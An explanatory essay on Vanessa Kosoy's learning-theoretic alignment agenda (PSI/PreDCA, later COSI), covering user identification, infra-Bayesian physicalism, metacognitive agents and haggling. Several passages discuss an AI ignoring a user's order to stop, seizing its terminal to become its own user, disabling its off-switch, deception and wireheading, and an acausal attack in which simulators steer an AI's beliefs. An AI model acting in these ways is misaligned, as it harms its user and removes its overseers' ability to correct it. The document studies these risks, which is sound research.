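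An AI wouldn't obviously do better than Ruth just by inferring her goals. It can presumably infer an agent's goals exactly only if the agent is perfect, which leaves nothing to improve. If the agent is imperfect, the AI's mistakes about those goals might cancel out the benefit of better planning. The AI therefore needs some advantage over the person. It could have more sensors and more ways to act, but Kosoy finds this disappointing on its own, because an AI should also be able to think better than its user. She prefers to treat the AI as a metacognitive agent with faster hardware. Ruth might compare ten ways of distributing mosquito nets on paper, while the AI could simulate a million.

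Physicalist goals can concern patients Ruth never observes, so the AI couldn't satisfy hers by showing her convincing films of healthy villages. Physicalism might also mean the designers don't have to define the boundary between Ruth and her surroundings. They could draw it at her muscles, at the surface of her brain or somewhere inside it, and an AI connected to sensors on her muscles might mistake the sensors for Ruth. PSI would instead search the universe for programs that score highly as agents. Kosoy doesn't know what boundary this would give for a human.

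For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI would do the following:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Pick out the user among them.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

It would then choose the policy π that maximises

Σ ζ(Θ) · E_Θ[U_Θ | π]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses that remain, ζ(Θ) is the prior probability of Θ, and U_Θ is the utility function of the user in Θ. The user is the agent in a short, tight causal loop with the AI during the AI's early history. In Ruth's case, some of the hypotheses might be these:

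| Hypothesis | Who is in a tight loop with the AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is at the terminal | Ruth | The AI counts Ruth's goals |
| Ruth and her brother are both at the terminal | Two people | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| The camera shows a recording and a simple script types the replies | No agent | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| The room is a detailed simulation that includes Ruth | The simulated Ruth | The AI counts her goals |

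The second row shows how strict the rule is. If Ruth's brother really is there, the AI discards the true hypothesis and has to act on the false ones that remain. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure the room contains no other agents. She compares the danger to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist fails to notice an insect in the machine with him.

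These steps specify what the AI should optimise, but no computer could carry them out for every hypothesis one by one. Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm will approximate the result, just as posterior sampling approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour in small worlds without traps.

She also considers the sum above a poor way to combine the goals of different possible users. Suppose that under one hypothesis the user is Ruth, and under another it is her colleague Omar. The AI would ignore what Ruth wants in Omar's world and what Omar wants in hers, even if each cared a lot about something that would cost the other very little. In an optional further step, the AI infers each candidate's beliefs as well as their goals and looks for a bargain between them. It maximises the product of their gains:

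(V_Ruth(π) − d_Ruth) · (V_Omar(π) − d_Omar)

Here V is the utility each candidate expects from the new policy, and d is the utility they expect from the policy the AI would otherwise have chosen. Suppose d is 10 for both Ruth and Omar. A bargain worth 12 to Ruth and 11 to Omar scores 2 × 1 = 2. One worth 11.5 to each scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the AI prefers it. This method, called Nash bargaining, also removes the need to measure the candidates' utilities on a common scale. Doubling all of Ruth's utilities doubles every bargain's score, so the ranking stays the same. If the AI added utilities instead, doubling hers would double her influence.

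### What would count as aligned?

To prove that PSI works, one needs a definition of success. Kosoy proposes what she calls Criterion A, under which an AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises

E_B[U | π]

where U is the user's utility function and B is the user's beliefs. Her argument is that choosing which AI to run is a decision like any other. If Ruth is rational, she will choose the AI that she expects to achieve the most for her goals, and she has only her own beliefs to base this expectation on.

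The criterion only requires the AI to start from beliefs like its user's, and the AI can revise them as it learns. Suppose Ruth, a doctor, thinks that two new vaccines are equally likely to be the one that works, and that the right one would save 1,000 people. If the AI had to choose immediately, she would expect it to save 500. If it could first run a trial that identifies the right vaccine 90% of the time, she would expect it to save 900. So by her own beliefs, she should want an AI that gathers evidence and ends up knowing more than she does.

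An AI can fail the criterion by having the wrong values or the wrong beliefs. Kosoy calls having the right values axiological alignment, which is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment. She calls having the right beliefs epistemic alignment, and argues that it implies inner alignment. An AI is inner aligned if its learning process doesn't produce a second agent with harmful goals. In an AI that learns by weighing hypotheses, such an agent could be part of a hypothesis. Even an AI with exactly Ruth's values might do terrible things if it believed a hypothesis she would have rejected.

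### Malign simulation hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described how this could happen to an agent with a Solomonoff prior. Some of the short programs in the prior describe universes where intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that agents elsewhere weigh hypotheses by simplicity, and might want to influence what those agents do. They could simulate an important AI's situation and put the simulated camera images in a place that takes few bits to describe. The hypothesis "my inputs are the images in that place" would then be quite simple, and would predict the AI's real observations correctly for as long as the simulators wanted. At a critical moment, they could make the AI's predictions depend on whether it did what they asked.

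This is called an acausal attack because the simulators have no contact with the real AI and affect it only through its reasoning about what they might do.

The bridge rule, which translates a theory of the universe into an agent's own inputs, makes the attack plausible. In this example with invented numbers, the AI and Ruth both reason like AIXI:

| | Ordinary world | Simulation built to fool the AI |
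|---|---|---|
| Bits to describe the universe | 400 | 450 |
| Bits to find the AI's inputs in it | 300 | 150 |
| Bits to find Ruth's inputs in it | 300 | 300 |
| Total for the AI | 700 | 600 |
| Total for Ruth | 700 | 750 |

The AI considers the simulation 2^100 times more probable than the ordinary world, while Ruth considers the ordinary world 2^50 times more probable. They disagree even though they live in the same room and see mostly the same things, because the simulators made only the AI's inputs easy to find. More data won't settle the disagreement as long as the simulation keeps copying reality.

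PreDCA's original defence was the classifier. The simulators could have chosen not to run the AI, so they are its precursors, and the AI would discard the hypothesis that they are simulating it if the classifier identified them as malign. Kosoy later thought of an argument that might make the classifier unnecessary.

### The agreement conjecture

A physicalist agent doesn't add any bits for a bridge rule, so both Ruth and the AI would compare 400 bits with 450 and agree that the ordinary world is more probable. Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture generalises this. If two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence, they should end up with similar beliefs.

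The conjecture allows for the AI and Ruth both accepting the simulation hypothesis. If the simulators' universe took only 350 bits to describe, both would think they were probably in it. The AI watches Ruth closely, so the simulators have to simulate her too in order to fool it. If the simulation runs Ruth's program, a physicalist Ruth expects to find herself there as well. An AI that acted on the simulation hypothesis would then be acting on something Ruth also had reason to believe, and inside the simulation it would still identify her as the user and serve her goals.

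One objection is that the simulators might need only a crude imitation of Ruth to fool the AI's camera and terminal. Ruth wouldn't regard the imitation as herself, so she would give the simulation little weight while the AI believed it. Kosoy replies that the AI would have to be unable to tell the imitation from the real person, and it's unclear how crude such an imitation could be. She adds that the agent detector could accept low-fidelity copies as users if necessary. But a more tolerant detector might also make it easier for the simulators to supply a fake Ruth with different goals.

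The conjecture is still informal. Physicalist agents choose a whole policy in advance and, strictly speaking, don't have updated beliefs, so "similar beliefs" has to mean that they behave as if they agreed. The conjecture also requires similar priors, and nobody knows how close a human's prior is to anything an engineer would write down. Kosoy argues that such differences disappear with enough learning if there are no traps, but she accepts that the real world has traps and that PSI may have to rely more on the prior it infers from the user.

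In 2022 she also wondered whether an agreement theorem might require the two agents to have similar utility functions. The AI gets its goals from whoever it believes the user is, so the argument could become circular. The AI and Ruth would have to share goals before the theorem could guarantee that they did. The 2023 statement of the conjecture doesn't include this condition, but without a proof it's hard to know whether the theorem needs it.

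Even a proof would cover only dangerous agents that are part of a hypothesis. A reader pointed out that a powerful AI would need complicated methods to search for good hypotheses, and a harmful agent could arise in that search. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm that provably converges to the right hypothesis, or at least one with a well-supported conjecture that it does. Another reader complained that this solves the problem by assuming a future theory with the necessary guarantees. The complaint fairly describes PSI in its present state, though Kosoy has never hidden that the protocol depends on the foundational research.

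A similar gap exists when the AI runs a program as an experiment and the program turns out to hack the computer. Kosoy hopes to give the AI a prior under which the vast majority of programs are harmless but a few aren't. The AI would have to be confident enough to run experiments without being reckless.

### Do people have utility functions?

PSI assumes Ruth has a utility function to infer. Like many people, she might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, she would want to reverse the second choice. It's unclear which preference the AI should serve. Some people also think of the mind as a group of agents that want different things.

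Kosoy's main reply is that the concept of alignment already assumes that people have values. Someone who asks whether an AI is safe or good, or which AI to build, is treating people as agents who can choose according to what they value. This may be only an approximation, but so is the Sun's centre of mass, which physicists use to calculate orbits even though they can't say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. For people with several conflicting selves, she says that the theory may need an extension, or that the selves may cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

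The reply shows that designers need some model of human values, but human values could be too vague or conflicted for one utility function to capture. The comparison with the Sun works because any reasonable way of drawing its edge gives almost the same orbits. Small differences in a model of human values, however, might matter enormously once a powerful AI started optimising. Kosoy doesn't think philosophical argument can settle this. She would start with the simplest model, see where it fails and compare it with cognitive science.

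### Are people physicalists?

The agreement conjecture applies only if Ruth is a physicalist agent. If she is, the AI can be one too, but under the original theory Ruth would then obey the monotonicity principle and never mind a computation being run. If she instead reasons from her own viewpoint, as AIXI does, Kosoy sees two options. The AI could give Ruth's viewpoint the special place in the universe that AIXI gives its own. Kosoy calls such an AI "transcartesian", but has only an early sketch of it. Or the AI could remain a physicalist and translate Ruth's goals into physicalist ones.

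Under the original theory, that translation would lose any wish for certain computations not to run. Kosoy suggested that this might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong reason to start those computations. But the suffering Ruth wants to end is already happening, and the AI would have no reason to stop it, except where doing so brought about something she values positively, such as healthy lives.

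The newer version of physicalism, which lacks the monotonicity principle, would let the AI share Ruth's wish. But it doesn't show that Ruth is a physicalist, so the argument for epistemic alignment still depends on that assumption.

### What if the AI gets the user wrong?

Many alignment researchers want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. PSI is not designed to be corrigible. Once the AI is confident that it has identified Ruth and understood her goals, it defers to her only as far as those goals require. If it has mistaken one of her habits for something she values, and she tells it to stop, it may carry on because it concludes that stopping would go against what she really wants.

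In 2022 Kosoy listed this as a weakness and hoped that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would help. She is pessimistic about approaches based on corrigibility because she doesn't find it a natural concept, which makes it hard to define and build. She thinks some weaker versions are feasible, such as a "Hippocratic" principle that would stop the AI from causing catastrophes out of ignorance. She has suggested combining this principle with PreDCA.

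Corrigibility may be hard to define, but PSI would benefit from its protection more than most designs would. PSI relies on a chain of definitions to find the user and her goals, and a mistake in any of those definitions could turn a very capable AI against the person it is supposed to serve. There will be no such mistake if the theorems and their assumptions hold, but if they don't, Ruth may not get a chance to fix it.

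### Computational superimitation

By 2026 the protocol had a new name, computational superimitation (COSI). Kosoy's list of posts, which runs to June 2025, does not describe COSI, and her funding appeal for CORAL still uses the name Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy made a similar change when she renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism Formal Computational Realism, so COSI might be much the same protocol in newer vocabulary. But no full specification of COSI is public, and there is not enough public information to say how its steps or assumptions differ from those of 2023.

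This worries some other researchers. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that nobody has precisely specified what relationship an AI should have to its user, and that even specifying one particular person mathematically is nearly impossible. For example, if the user is defined as "the agent with access to this terminal", the AI might seize the terminal and become its own user. The post says that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them. Its author hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then build a superintelligence.

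PreDCA and PSI address the terminal example by defining the user by the AI's early history, since seizing the terminal later doesn't change who was sitting at it then. Some other part of the definition could still be wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

Kosoy replied on behalf of herself and CORAL, adding that Appel might see things differently. She does hope to build a superintelligence based on COSI or some later form of it, but only under these conditions:

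- The theory is much more developed than it is now.
- Researchers have tested the assumptions thoroughly in theory. They would reduce them to a simple core, work out what follows from it and connect it to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- Researchers have also tested the assumptions in practice, by building scaled-down models and examining them with interpretability tools that come out of the theory.
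- It is not feasible to wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

The last condition, which concerns CORAL's rivals, could be met long before the others. Kosoy requires all four, so an emergency alone wouldn't justify building COSI. But she doesn't specify in these conditions how much testing would be enough, and CORAL would presumably have to judge this under great pressure.

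Kosoy says CORAL will publicly support a global moratorium on AI development, including its own. Without a moratorium, CORAL doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. She also says the group is very interested in thoughtful criticism from other researchers, but they can't criticise COSI in detail until CORAL publishes it.

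## Which parts of the route are still missing?

Kosoy won't build COSI until the theory behind it is far more developed. Yet in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she already called its predecessor, PSI, an "end-to-end proposal" for solving alignment, though a fairly speculative one. A proposal can cover every step from theory to machine even if most of the steps lack a proof. The steps are roughly these:

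| Link | Status | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds for worlds without traps, when the true world is a hypothesis | Proved for many classes | Standard learning theory |
| Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian laws | Proved for some narrow families | Infradistributions, which have a full definition |
| Regret bounds that make allowance for unguessable passwords | Conjectured | Ordinary regret bounds |
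| A rich prior that favours simplicity and allows efficient planning | Informal (a list of requirements and some candidate languages) | A good regret bound to aim for |
| Metacognitive agents | Partly defined, main guarantees unproved | Infra-Bayesian laws, an efficient prior over computations |
| Guarantees for several agents | Follow from infra-Bayesian learning in two-player zero-sum games, conjectured elsewhere | Infra-Bayesian learning |
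| Physicalism | Defined, basic properties proved, no learning theorems | Infradistributions, beliefs about computations |
| Measuring agency and inferring goals | Defined for agents with unlimited computing time, main conjecture false as first stated | An efficient prior, for realistic agents |
| Finding the user | Informal | Physicalism, the agency measure |
| Pursuing the user's goals better than the user does | Informal | Metacognitive agents, inferred goals |
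| Agreement between the AI's beliefs and the user's | Conjectured informally | Physicalism, similar priors |
| A proof that PSI is aligned | Informal outline | All the links specific to the protocol |
| A built system | Only a toy infra-Bayesian agent exists | An efficient algorithm, the alignment proof, facts from other sciences |

Most of the proofs concern the first few rows, and everything from finding the user onward is informal. Some rows also depend on others. In December 2024 Kosoy described the monotonicity principle as by far the biggest problem with physicalism, and therefore with PSI. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the principle in April 2025, but any later result that relied on the old definitions needs checking against the new ones. Kosoy also expects that if the separate lines of research succeed, someone will still have to merge them into a single theory.

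More entries in the table depend on the efficient prior than on any other missing piece. Kosoy wants metacognitive and physicalist versions of it, and she says in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a realistic agency measure should also be based on it.

### A prior that a computer can use

Kosoy's name for the missing middle ground between the Solomonoff prior and small tables of states is the "frugal universal prior". It has to meet four requirements:

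- Hypotheses with simpler descriptions get a higher probability.
- Some of the hypotheses are sophisticated enough to describe the real world.
- A computer can find a nearly optimal policy for any one hypothesis, in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

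The third requirement is hard to reconcile with the second. Suppose a room contains 100 objects, each with 10 possible states. The room then has 10^100 possible states, and standard planning methods need time that grows with this number. But if the objects don't affect each other, 100 small tables of 10 rows each describe the room completely, and the agent can plan with those. To manage a realistic world, an agent has to exploit such structure, including separate places or fast processes inside slow ones. Kosoy therefore looks for a "compositional" language, which builds large models out of small parts.

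AIXI uses ordinary programs, which are compositional but can run for an arbitrarily long time or never halt. Adding a time limit hasn't worked well, and Kosoy suspects this is because the limit has nothing to do with how the parts of a program fit together. Limiting simulation time would also be wrong because a world can be easy to simulate and still take a lot of computation to plan for. For instance, when an agent sees only part of the state, finding even an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

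Kosoy has three candidate languages and thinks the right answer may combine them. One of them, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large decision problems from small ones with two operations. The first places side by side processes that don't interact, and the second arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. A delivery robot might have a slow process for choosing streets and a fast one for crossing each junction. Crossing the junction matters only because of the street beyond it, so the hierarchy also gives a natural definition of instrumental value. The language meets the planning requirement, since a computer can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. It is doubtful that it meets the richness requirement, because most things in the world interact. Kosoy wants to add more operations, an infra-Bayesian version and regret bounds. At the end of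 2024 her students had an unpublished draft on the language, which she hoped they would finish in 2025.

String machines have the opposite problem. They use string diagrams, a notation from category theory in which wires connect boxes, to construct automata, machines that move between states as they read input. One version can build any computer program, so the language is rich enough, but it is hard to restrict without losing too much. Kosoy says there are natural ways to do this, and in 2024 Ali Cataltepe, working with her, found a way to account for running time within the formalism. Kosoy still lists the language's exact power, and algorithms for learning and planning with it, as open questions.

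Infra-Bayesian logic is the least finished of the three. In ordinary logic, a statement such as "the lamp is dark on every second press" corresponds to the set of histories in which it is true. In infra-Bayesian logic it corresponds to an infradistribution, so statements can also express probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. This suits infra-Bayesian hypotheses about hidden states, but technical difficulties have left the meaning of some formulas undefined. A more limited version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing what an agent might face. There are hints that the simplest fragment might be easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, though this is unclear.

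Kosoy's 2025 paper on ambiguous online learning was her first rigorous work on compositional learning. An agent that builds its model one part at a time needs a way to represent a partial model. Infra-Bayesian laws provide one, but maximin makes the treatment of the unknown part depend heavily on the reward function. An agent learning how doors work presumably shouldn't have to learn it differently for each goal. The paper's ambiguous hypotheses avoid this problem because they list possible answers and don't involve rewards.

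In a comment on the paper, Kosoy reports that its measure of difficulty behaves well when one splits some hypothesis classes into parts, but that her attempts to get efficient compositional algorithms from it "haven't produced much so far". Her work with Appel had meanwhile suggested that an easier version, in which the learner predicts a single answer, is more natural. By then she was more optimistic about other approaches, which she had not yet described.

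At least one outsider has taken up the problem. Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA* describes a one-person project to find a more informative measure of simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable and doesn't reliably rank hypotheses of similar complexity. If changing the programming language can shift complexities by up to 100 bits, calling a 520-bit hypothesis simpler than a 550-bit one isn't meaningful. Any prior that an agent actually uses has to settle such comparisons.

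The frugal prior would also help answer a question outside the protocol: why do selection pressures like evolution produce agents that can learn? *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* sketches an argument about a world too complex for any program to describe. Suppose some computable policy is nearly optimal there in the long run. If the policy did this well only in that world, the policy and the reward function would specify the world in a finite number of bits, which is impossible. The policy must therefore do well in infinitely many worlds, so it is in effect a learning algorithm. But the argument ignores computing time, and Kosoy thinks a version for realistic agents may need the frugal prior.

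### Metacognitive agents

Even with an efficient prior, the agent would still face traps, which the fourth requirement assumes don't exist. Physical experiments can be fatal, but most calculations are harmless, so a metacognitive agent learns from the outputs of programs it chooses to run, as well as from acting on the world and observing it.

Such an agent can put its hypotheses about the world "inside quotation", as Kosoy calls it. It can believe "the world behaves as program P does" without knowing what P will output, just as a meteorologist can write down the equations that govern the weather without being able to solve them. This hypothesis is short, and it may be exactly true even if the world is too complicated for the agent to simulate. The agent is then ignorant only of what programs output. No program can compute all of these outputs, so the agent can never have a complete true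 theory of them and needs infra-Bayesian methods to learn about them.

Suppose an agent has to cross a marsh and has so many hypotheses about where the ground is soft that finding the Bayes-optimal route would take far too long. If it can still calculate how likely its next step is to be safe after any given series of steps, it can use those probabilities to simulate crossings that reflect its own uncertainty, and sinking in a simulation does no harm. After many simulated crossings, it may discover that ground with reeds is always firm. It can then keep to the reeds in the real marsh and learn the rest by ordinary trial and error.

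Kosoy calls a rule like the one about reeds a metahypothesis. Her sketch treats finding one as a learning problem that doesn't require risky exploration. The agent would keep looking for such rules as it gathers evidence, and could act on a useful one whenever its current beliefs allowed it. The guarantee therefore depends on what rules those beliefs allow, and it is weak for an agent in a marsh with no such pattern. Calculation also can't replace missing information. In the example where one of two actions leads to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, simulations would only confirm that both are equally risky.

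Agents that can calculate need a different standard of regret. Suppose the left button lights the lamp when the next digit of π is even, and the right button lights it when the digit is odd. An agent compared with someone who treats the digits as unknowable can have no regret without ever using its computer. Someone who knew all of mathematics would light the lamp every time, but no real agent could match that if computing each digit took a century. Kosoy instead compares the agent with the best policy that can run programs but doesn't know their outputs in advance. She argues that this standard is more demanding than ordinary infra-Bayesian regret but still feasible.

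The agent might also learn how to learn. After working on many problems, it could come to believe that a certain prior is a good starting point for the next ones. Kosoy has formally defined this ability, which she calls recursive metalearning. The definition requires that the agent can learn "the belief that this program represents is true" nearly as easily as the belief itself. She hasn't given an algorithm that meets this requirement.

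The best-known theory of uncertainty about mathematics is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities work like prices in a market, and no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives several reasons why this isn't enough for an agent:

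- The guarantee concerns only the quality of the beliefs, whereas an agent needs to know how well it will achieve its goals.
- It holds in the limit and says nothing useful about how long that takes. The algorithm learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which is astronomically inefficient compared with choosing which programs to run.
- The theory isn't concerned with practical limits on computing.
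- The algorithm doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning.

These are fair criticisms of logical induction as a theory of agents, but Garrabrant and colleagues did construct an algorithm and prove that it works. There is no comparable theorem yet for metacognitive agents. The two approaches may also be closer than they appear from this list. At the end of 2024, Kosoy said that Appel's work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds had important connections to Garrabrant's theory and offered a sketch of how to unify them. The resulting 2025 paper uses a market of bettors to estimate which laws are true.

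An algorithm could build on research on learning automata. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a number of questions polynomial in the number of states, if it can test the automaton on inputs of its choice and get a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong. A metacognitive agent can run tests on programs, but it has nobody to supply counterexamples. Kosoy suggests that it could keep using its current guess until a prediction fails, and treat the failure as the counterexample. It would then make only a polynomial number of mistakes. This isn't yet enough for string machines, because a short diagram can describe an automaton with an enormous number of states.

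All this assumes that running a program rarely does lasting damage. Kosoy suggests slightly randomising the code on each run as a partial defence against the cases where it does.

In December 2024 Kosoy wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but still lacked an in-depth analysis. They are now one of CORAL's three main areas, along with compositional learning and multi-agent theory. They also come first in the list of student projects in Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. A typical project would explain an existing idea more rigorously and perhaps prove some basic results, so even the groundwork was unfinished then.

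### Several agents and haggling

Kosoy considers the theory of multiple agents one of the most confusing parts of the subject. It matters for alignment because an AI has to interact with its user, may have to serve several users at once, and may meet other AIs.

Two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, are the easy case because each player can treat the other as Murphy. If both can randomise, and each has a hypothesis that fits the game, infra-Bayesian learning leads them to a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Most dealings between people, or between an AI and its user, aren't zero-sum, because both sides can gain by cooperating.

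Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) develops an idea of Kosoy's for such cases. Two agents play the same game over and over. Each has a finite list of hypotheses about how the other might respond, and each follows this procedure:

1. Discard any hypothesis that the other player's moves have contradicted.
2. Among the rest, pick the one that promises the highest reward, using the prior to choose between ties.
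3. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, then start again.

One hypothesis, "anything might happen", is always on the list, so the agents never run out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each agent gets 2 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent begins with the hypothesis that it can defect while the other cooperates. Both defect and find out they were wrong. They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, perhaps that they can defect nine times in ten while the other still cooperates. These fail too, and both agents keep lowering the score they demand. If they lower it at about the same rate, both eventually demand 2 points a round, which they can get by both cooperating.

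The two agents still have to start cooperating at the same time. Gabor's solution relies on hypotheses of the form "if I play this particular sequence of moves, the other player will cooperate from then on, as long as I do". The other player doesn't have to know the sequence. If one agent finishes its sequence while the other is still defecting, its hypothesis fails and it tries another. If both finish at once, each sees the other cooperate as expected, and neither has a reason to stop. With enough sequences of different lengths, they should eventually finish at the same time.

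An agent that lowers its demands more slowly can get a better deal. If one agent holds out for 2.4 points a round, the other can still get 1.2. Both cooperate in 60% of rounds, and the stubborn agent defects alone in the rest. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. But it is hardly fair, and a user who bargained with a more stubborn AI could get the worse deal. If one agent gives up far too quickly, it may end up assuming only that anything might happen, and always defect. The other's best response is to defect as well, so both get 1.

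Gabor proves a guarantee for each agent separately. If one of its hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent gets at least about as much reward per round as that hypothesis implies it can. This holds because false hypotheses lose the agent little reward. Until a false hypothesis is ruled out, the agent keeps returning to the same states of its model, and each round trip yields at least roughly the reward the hypothesis implies. Once it is ruled out, the agent moves on to another hypothesis from its finite list.

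It is still only a conjecture that the agents will end up cooperating. Gabor conjectures that two players will settle either near a Pareto-efficient outcome or where one gets only what it could guarantee alone and the other responds as well as possible. Gabor argues for this by comparing the agents to random walkers who eventually meet. But by the time the agents' demands are realistic, they may already have ruled out many of the passwords they need. Gabor hopes that passwords that tolerate small deviations would solve this.

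The set-up is also quite restricted. The hypotheses specify which moves are possible, but not how probable they are. They must also allow the agent to return to the starting state, which excludes an opponent that never forgives a defection. With three or more players, cooperation can fail even in an informal analysis. Gabor describes a game in which two players get what they ask for and stop bargaining, although another outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one.

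Copies of one program that receive different roles in a game have another way to cooperate. Each copy can treat the others as perfect predictors of its behaviour, as in Newcomb's problem. If the law makes Murphy predict the agent's behaviour in every role before the roles are assigned, the best policy maximises a weighted average of the payoffs in all the roles. The agent's prior over roles supplies the weights, so it acts as a standard of fairness. Kosoy would like to extend this to agents that are similar but not identical. Haggling is more promising for an AI and a human, because it allows them to have different priors and goals.

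At the end of 2024, Kosoy called haggling the most promising approach to multiple agents. She was more cautious in a later review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, where she disclosed that she had guided the work. She called the argument for cooperation "pretty informal" and said it lacked even a rigorous conjecture. Reasonable demands on a single agent may already lead to haggling. If they don't, researchers would have to add haggling as a requirement and find algorithms that meet it efficiently. Kosoy is much more confident about the theory of single agents, where she thinks physicalism is close to at least the right kind of definition.

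### From an informal model to a machine

Kosoy plans to solve the problems with AIXI fairly well before putting most of the effort into the protocol. PSI would then go through several stages.

In 2023 it was an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not yet rigorous. Once part of it is precise enough for researchers to prove theorems about it under completely unrealistic assumptions, that part becomes a toy model. The first version might allow the AI unlimited computing power. A later one might require its computing time to be polynomial in the number of states, and a stricter one would require it to be polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. The room with 100 objects has 10^100 states but a description of perhaps a page, so the strictest version needs something like the frugal prior.

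A semi-realistic model is one people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, for example if all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years to get the AI running. At this stage, researchers would also work out which features of the model are essential for alignment and which they can safely change.

The last stage is a real implementation. The more closely it follows the model, the more assurance a proof would provide. At best, engineers would run the algorithm from the theorem and formally verify that the theorem holds for the actual code. A weaker option that Kosoy describes is to prove the theorem for an algorithm too slow to be competitive, then argue that the differences between it and the real code don't affect safety. Weaker still, the real algorithm might resemble the ideal one only as much as deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of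 actions, resembles the simple textbook method it came from. The real algorithm would then rely heavily on heuristics, so the proof would offer some hope of safety but wouldn't guarantee it.

Mathematics can't settle everything the design depends on. A theorem might establish how much worse the AI performs as its prior gets further from the user's, but only research on people could show how far apart the two priors are. Cognitive science would also have to help determine whether humans reason like physicalist agents and how high to set the threshold for agency. Physics might be relevant to whether a computation can have dangerous side effects, and engineers would have to ensure the room and hardware satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Kosoy has written that the only thing she would absolutely have to know before using a superintelligence is that it is aligned, and that her evidence would be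 a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions had been validated by computational experiments and other sciences.

### What "self-contained" means here

The agenda is self-contained. It proposes a definition of an agent, a criterion for alignment, a protocol meant to satisfy that criterion, and a plan for building the result, so no other alignment programme has to succeed first. Kosoy says that she finds other agendas useful mostly to the extent that they can be combined with hers.

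The agenda depends on outside work. Its research on regret bounds extends a measure that Dylan Foster and colleagues invented for ordinary learning problems, and its research on metacognitive agents may rely on decades of work on automata. The frugal prior might come from academic research on deep learning, which Kosoy considers relevant but leaves mostly to others. Facts about humans and hardware also have to come from outside the agenda.

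The protocol is also the part Kosoy defends least strongly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls the case for a mathematical theory of agents "much more robust" than the case for PSI. A reader could accept her reasons for the theory and reject the protocol, but the agenda would then need someone else's protocol to produce an aligned AI. If that protocol were debate, for example, the theory would have to cover how a human judge evaluates arguments, which PSI doesn't require.

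## Could the theory apply to real AI systems in time?

The agents in Kosoy's theorems have explicit hypotheses and revise them by known rules. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and nobody can list a network's hypotheses or write down its prior. Even researchers who admire the agenda disagree about whether its results will apply to such systems. The results would also have to come before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

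### Can a regret bound rule out strange failures?

Most alignment researchers start from an algorithm that might lead to general intelligence and try to make it safe. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, does this with the learning algorithms of the human brain. Kosoy instead starts from a precise requirement that would be enough to make any AI safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it.

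Byrnes thought this difference mattered less than how the two of them deal with failures such as deception, resistance to being switched off, and wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward. He expected to need a specific solution to each. A regret bound would instead rule them all out indirectly, because an AI that did any of these would score badly on its objective.

He tested this idea on one of Kosoy's proposals. It applies her Hippocratic principle that, judged by the user's own beliefs, an AI shouldn't make things worse than if the user had worked alone. The user and the AI share a keyboard. The user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail at her task within the next hour, the next month and so on. The AI learns to predict what she will type and how she will later judge the results.

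To take over for an hour, the AI imagines five things she might do and picks the one it expects to leave her most hopeful. If her own behaviour has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the AI's has at most a 5% chance, because it can cause a disaster only if at least one of the five options is disastrous. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra risk.

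Byrnes accepted that this would be safe if the AI predicted well and could affect the world only through the keyboard. But he doubted that a safe algorithm could predict well enough. Suppose the user is about to type a new idea about alignment. To predict what she will think of it in a month, the AI has to come up with the idea and work out its consequences. Byrnes argued that an AI can't do this just by updating probabilities on a list of hypotheses. It has to try out lines of thought, learn which ones work and set itself subgoals, such as mastering a branch of mathematics. He called this "RL-on-thoughts", after reinforcement learning. An AI that plans in order to understand something might also plan to disable its off-switch, because being turned off would stop it from reaching that understanding.

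If only a special safeguard prevents this failure, nobody can prove a good regret bound for the algorithm with the safeguard removed, so the proof has to include an analysis of the failure. Published regret proofs read like ordinary statistics and contain no mention of off-switches. But Byrnes expected that proofs for really powerful learners, if they exist, would have to include long discussions of such failures.

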